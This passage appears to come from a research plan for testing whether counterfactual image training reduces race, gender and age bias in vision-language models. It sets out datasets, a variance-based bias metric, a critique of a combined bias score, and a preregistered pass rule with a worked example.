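| SocialCounterfactuals | The dataset and concepts | Race, gender, age |
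| Workplace photographs with edited faces | Real scenes and occupations | Race, gender |
| FairFace | Real faces without context, and occupations | Race, gender, age |

*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* swaps its two face collections and repeats its tests. The developer could do the same by training on SocialCounterfactuals and testing on CMSC.

**Training runs.** The developer trains the counterfactual model and both control models five times each. Cheng and colleagues estimate about 18 GPU hours per run, so the 15 runs take about 270 GPU hours. The developer chooses the learning rate using only the training concepts and a general benchmark, and doesn't look at the other test results until all settings are final.

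The main question is the neutral "Which of these best describes the person?" The options include "can't tell" and appear in random order. The developer also repeats the test with Cheng and colleagues' wording, with the props hidden, and with blank pictures.

The main score is the corrected variance of the groups' label rates, calculated separately for each attribute and averaged over concepts. It uses every group, so one extreme value has less influence than in MaxSkew or MinSkew. If the groups' rates typically differ from their average by 5 percentage points, the variance is 0.0025. Reducing the typical difference to 4 points lowers the variance by 36%. The developer also reports Skew for every group and label, and accuracy on pictures with a known answer.

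*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* suggests combining bias and its sensitivity to altered images in one score, bias × (1 + αΔ), where Δ is the average relative change in the bias score. The paper treats a model with a bias of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% as more trustworthy than one with a bias of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%. But when α is 1, the first model scores 0.055 and the second 0.045, so the second gets the better (lower) score. The formula favors the first model only when α is above 2. Reporting bias and Δ separately is safer.

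**Pass rule.** The developer writes down the rule before running the final tests. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but a reasonable version would be:

1. On new scenes of the training concepts, the variance for race falls by at least 36%. If it doesn't, the training has failed and the transfer tests can't be interpreted.
2. On the other four test sets, the variance falls by at least 36% for every attribute scored, and the 95% confidence interval for each change excludes zero.
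3. In each of those tests, the counterfactual model has a lower variance than both control models, again with an interval that excludes zero.
4. On FairFace, no group drops below half its proper share of a label if it was above half before training. This applies to labels that the model gives to at least 210 faces, since smaller counts are too noisy. The developer lists the remaining labels separately.
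5. Accuracy on pictures with a known answer and scores on general benchmarks fall by no more than one percentage point.

The second condition covers nine combinations of test set and attribute. Because the model must pass all nine, having many tests raises the chance of an unlucky failure but not of a lucky pass, which is a good reason to use large test sets. The fourth condition would catch a failure like Qwen-VL's.

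Suppose the results for gender are as follows:

| Test images | Fall in variance, recognition control | Fall in variance, counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|
| SocialCounterfactuals | 50% | 55% |
| Edited workplace photographs | 40% | 45% |
| FairFace | 4% | 5% |

The model fails the rule on FairFace. On the other two sets, it does only slightly better than a control that never saw a face in training, so most of the improvement comes from recognising scenes. More pictures with obvious props probably wouldn't help. The developer could instead add pictures that give no clue to the person's role, with "can't tell" as the correct answer, and rerun the plan on new test images.
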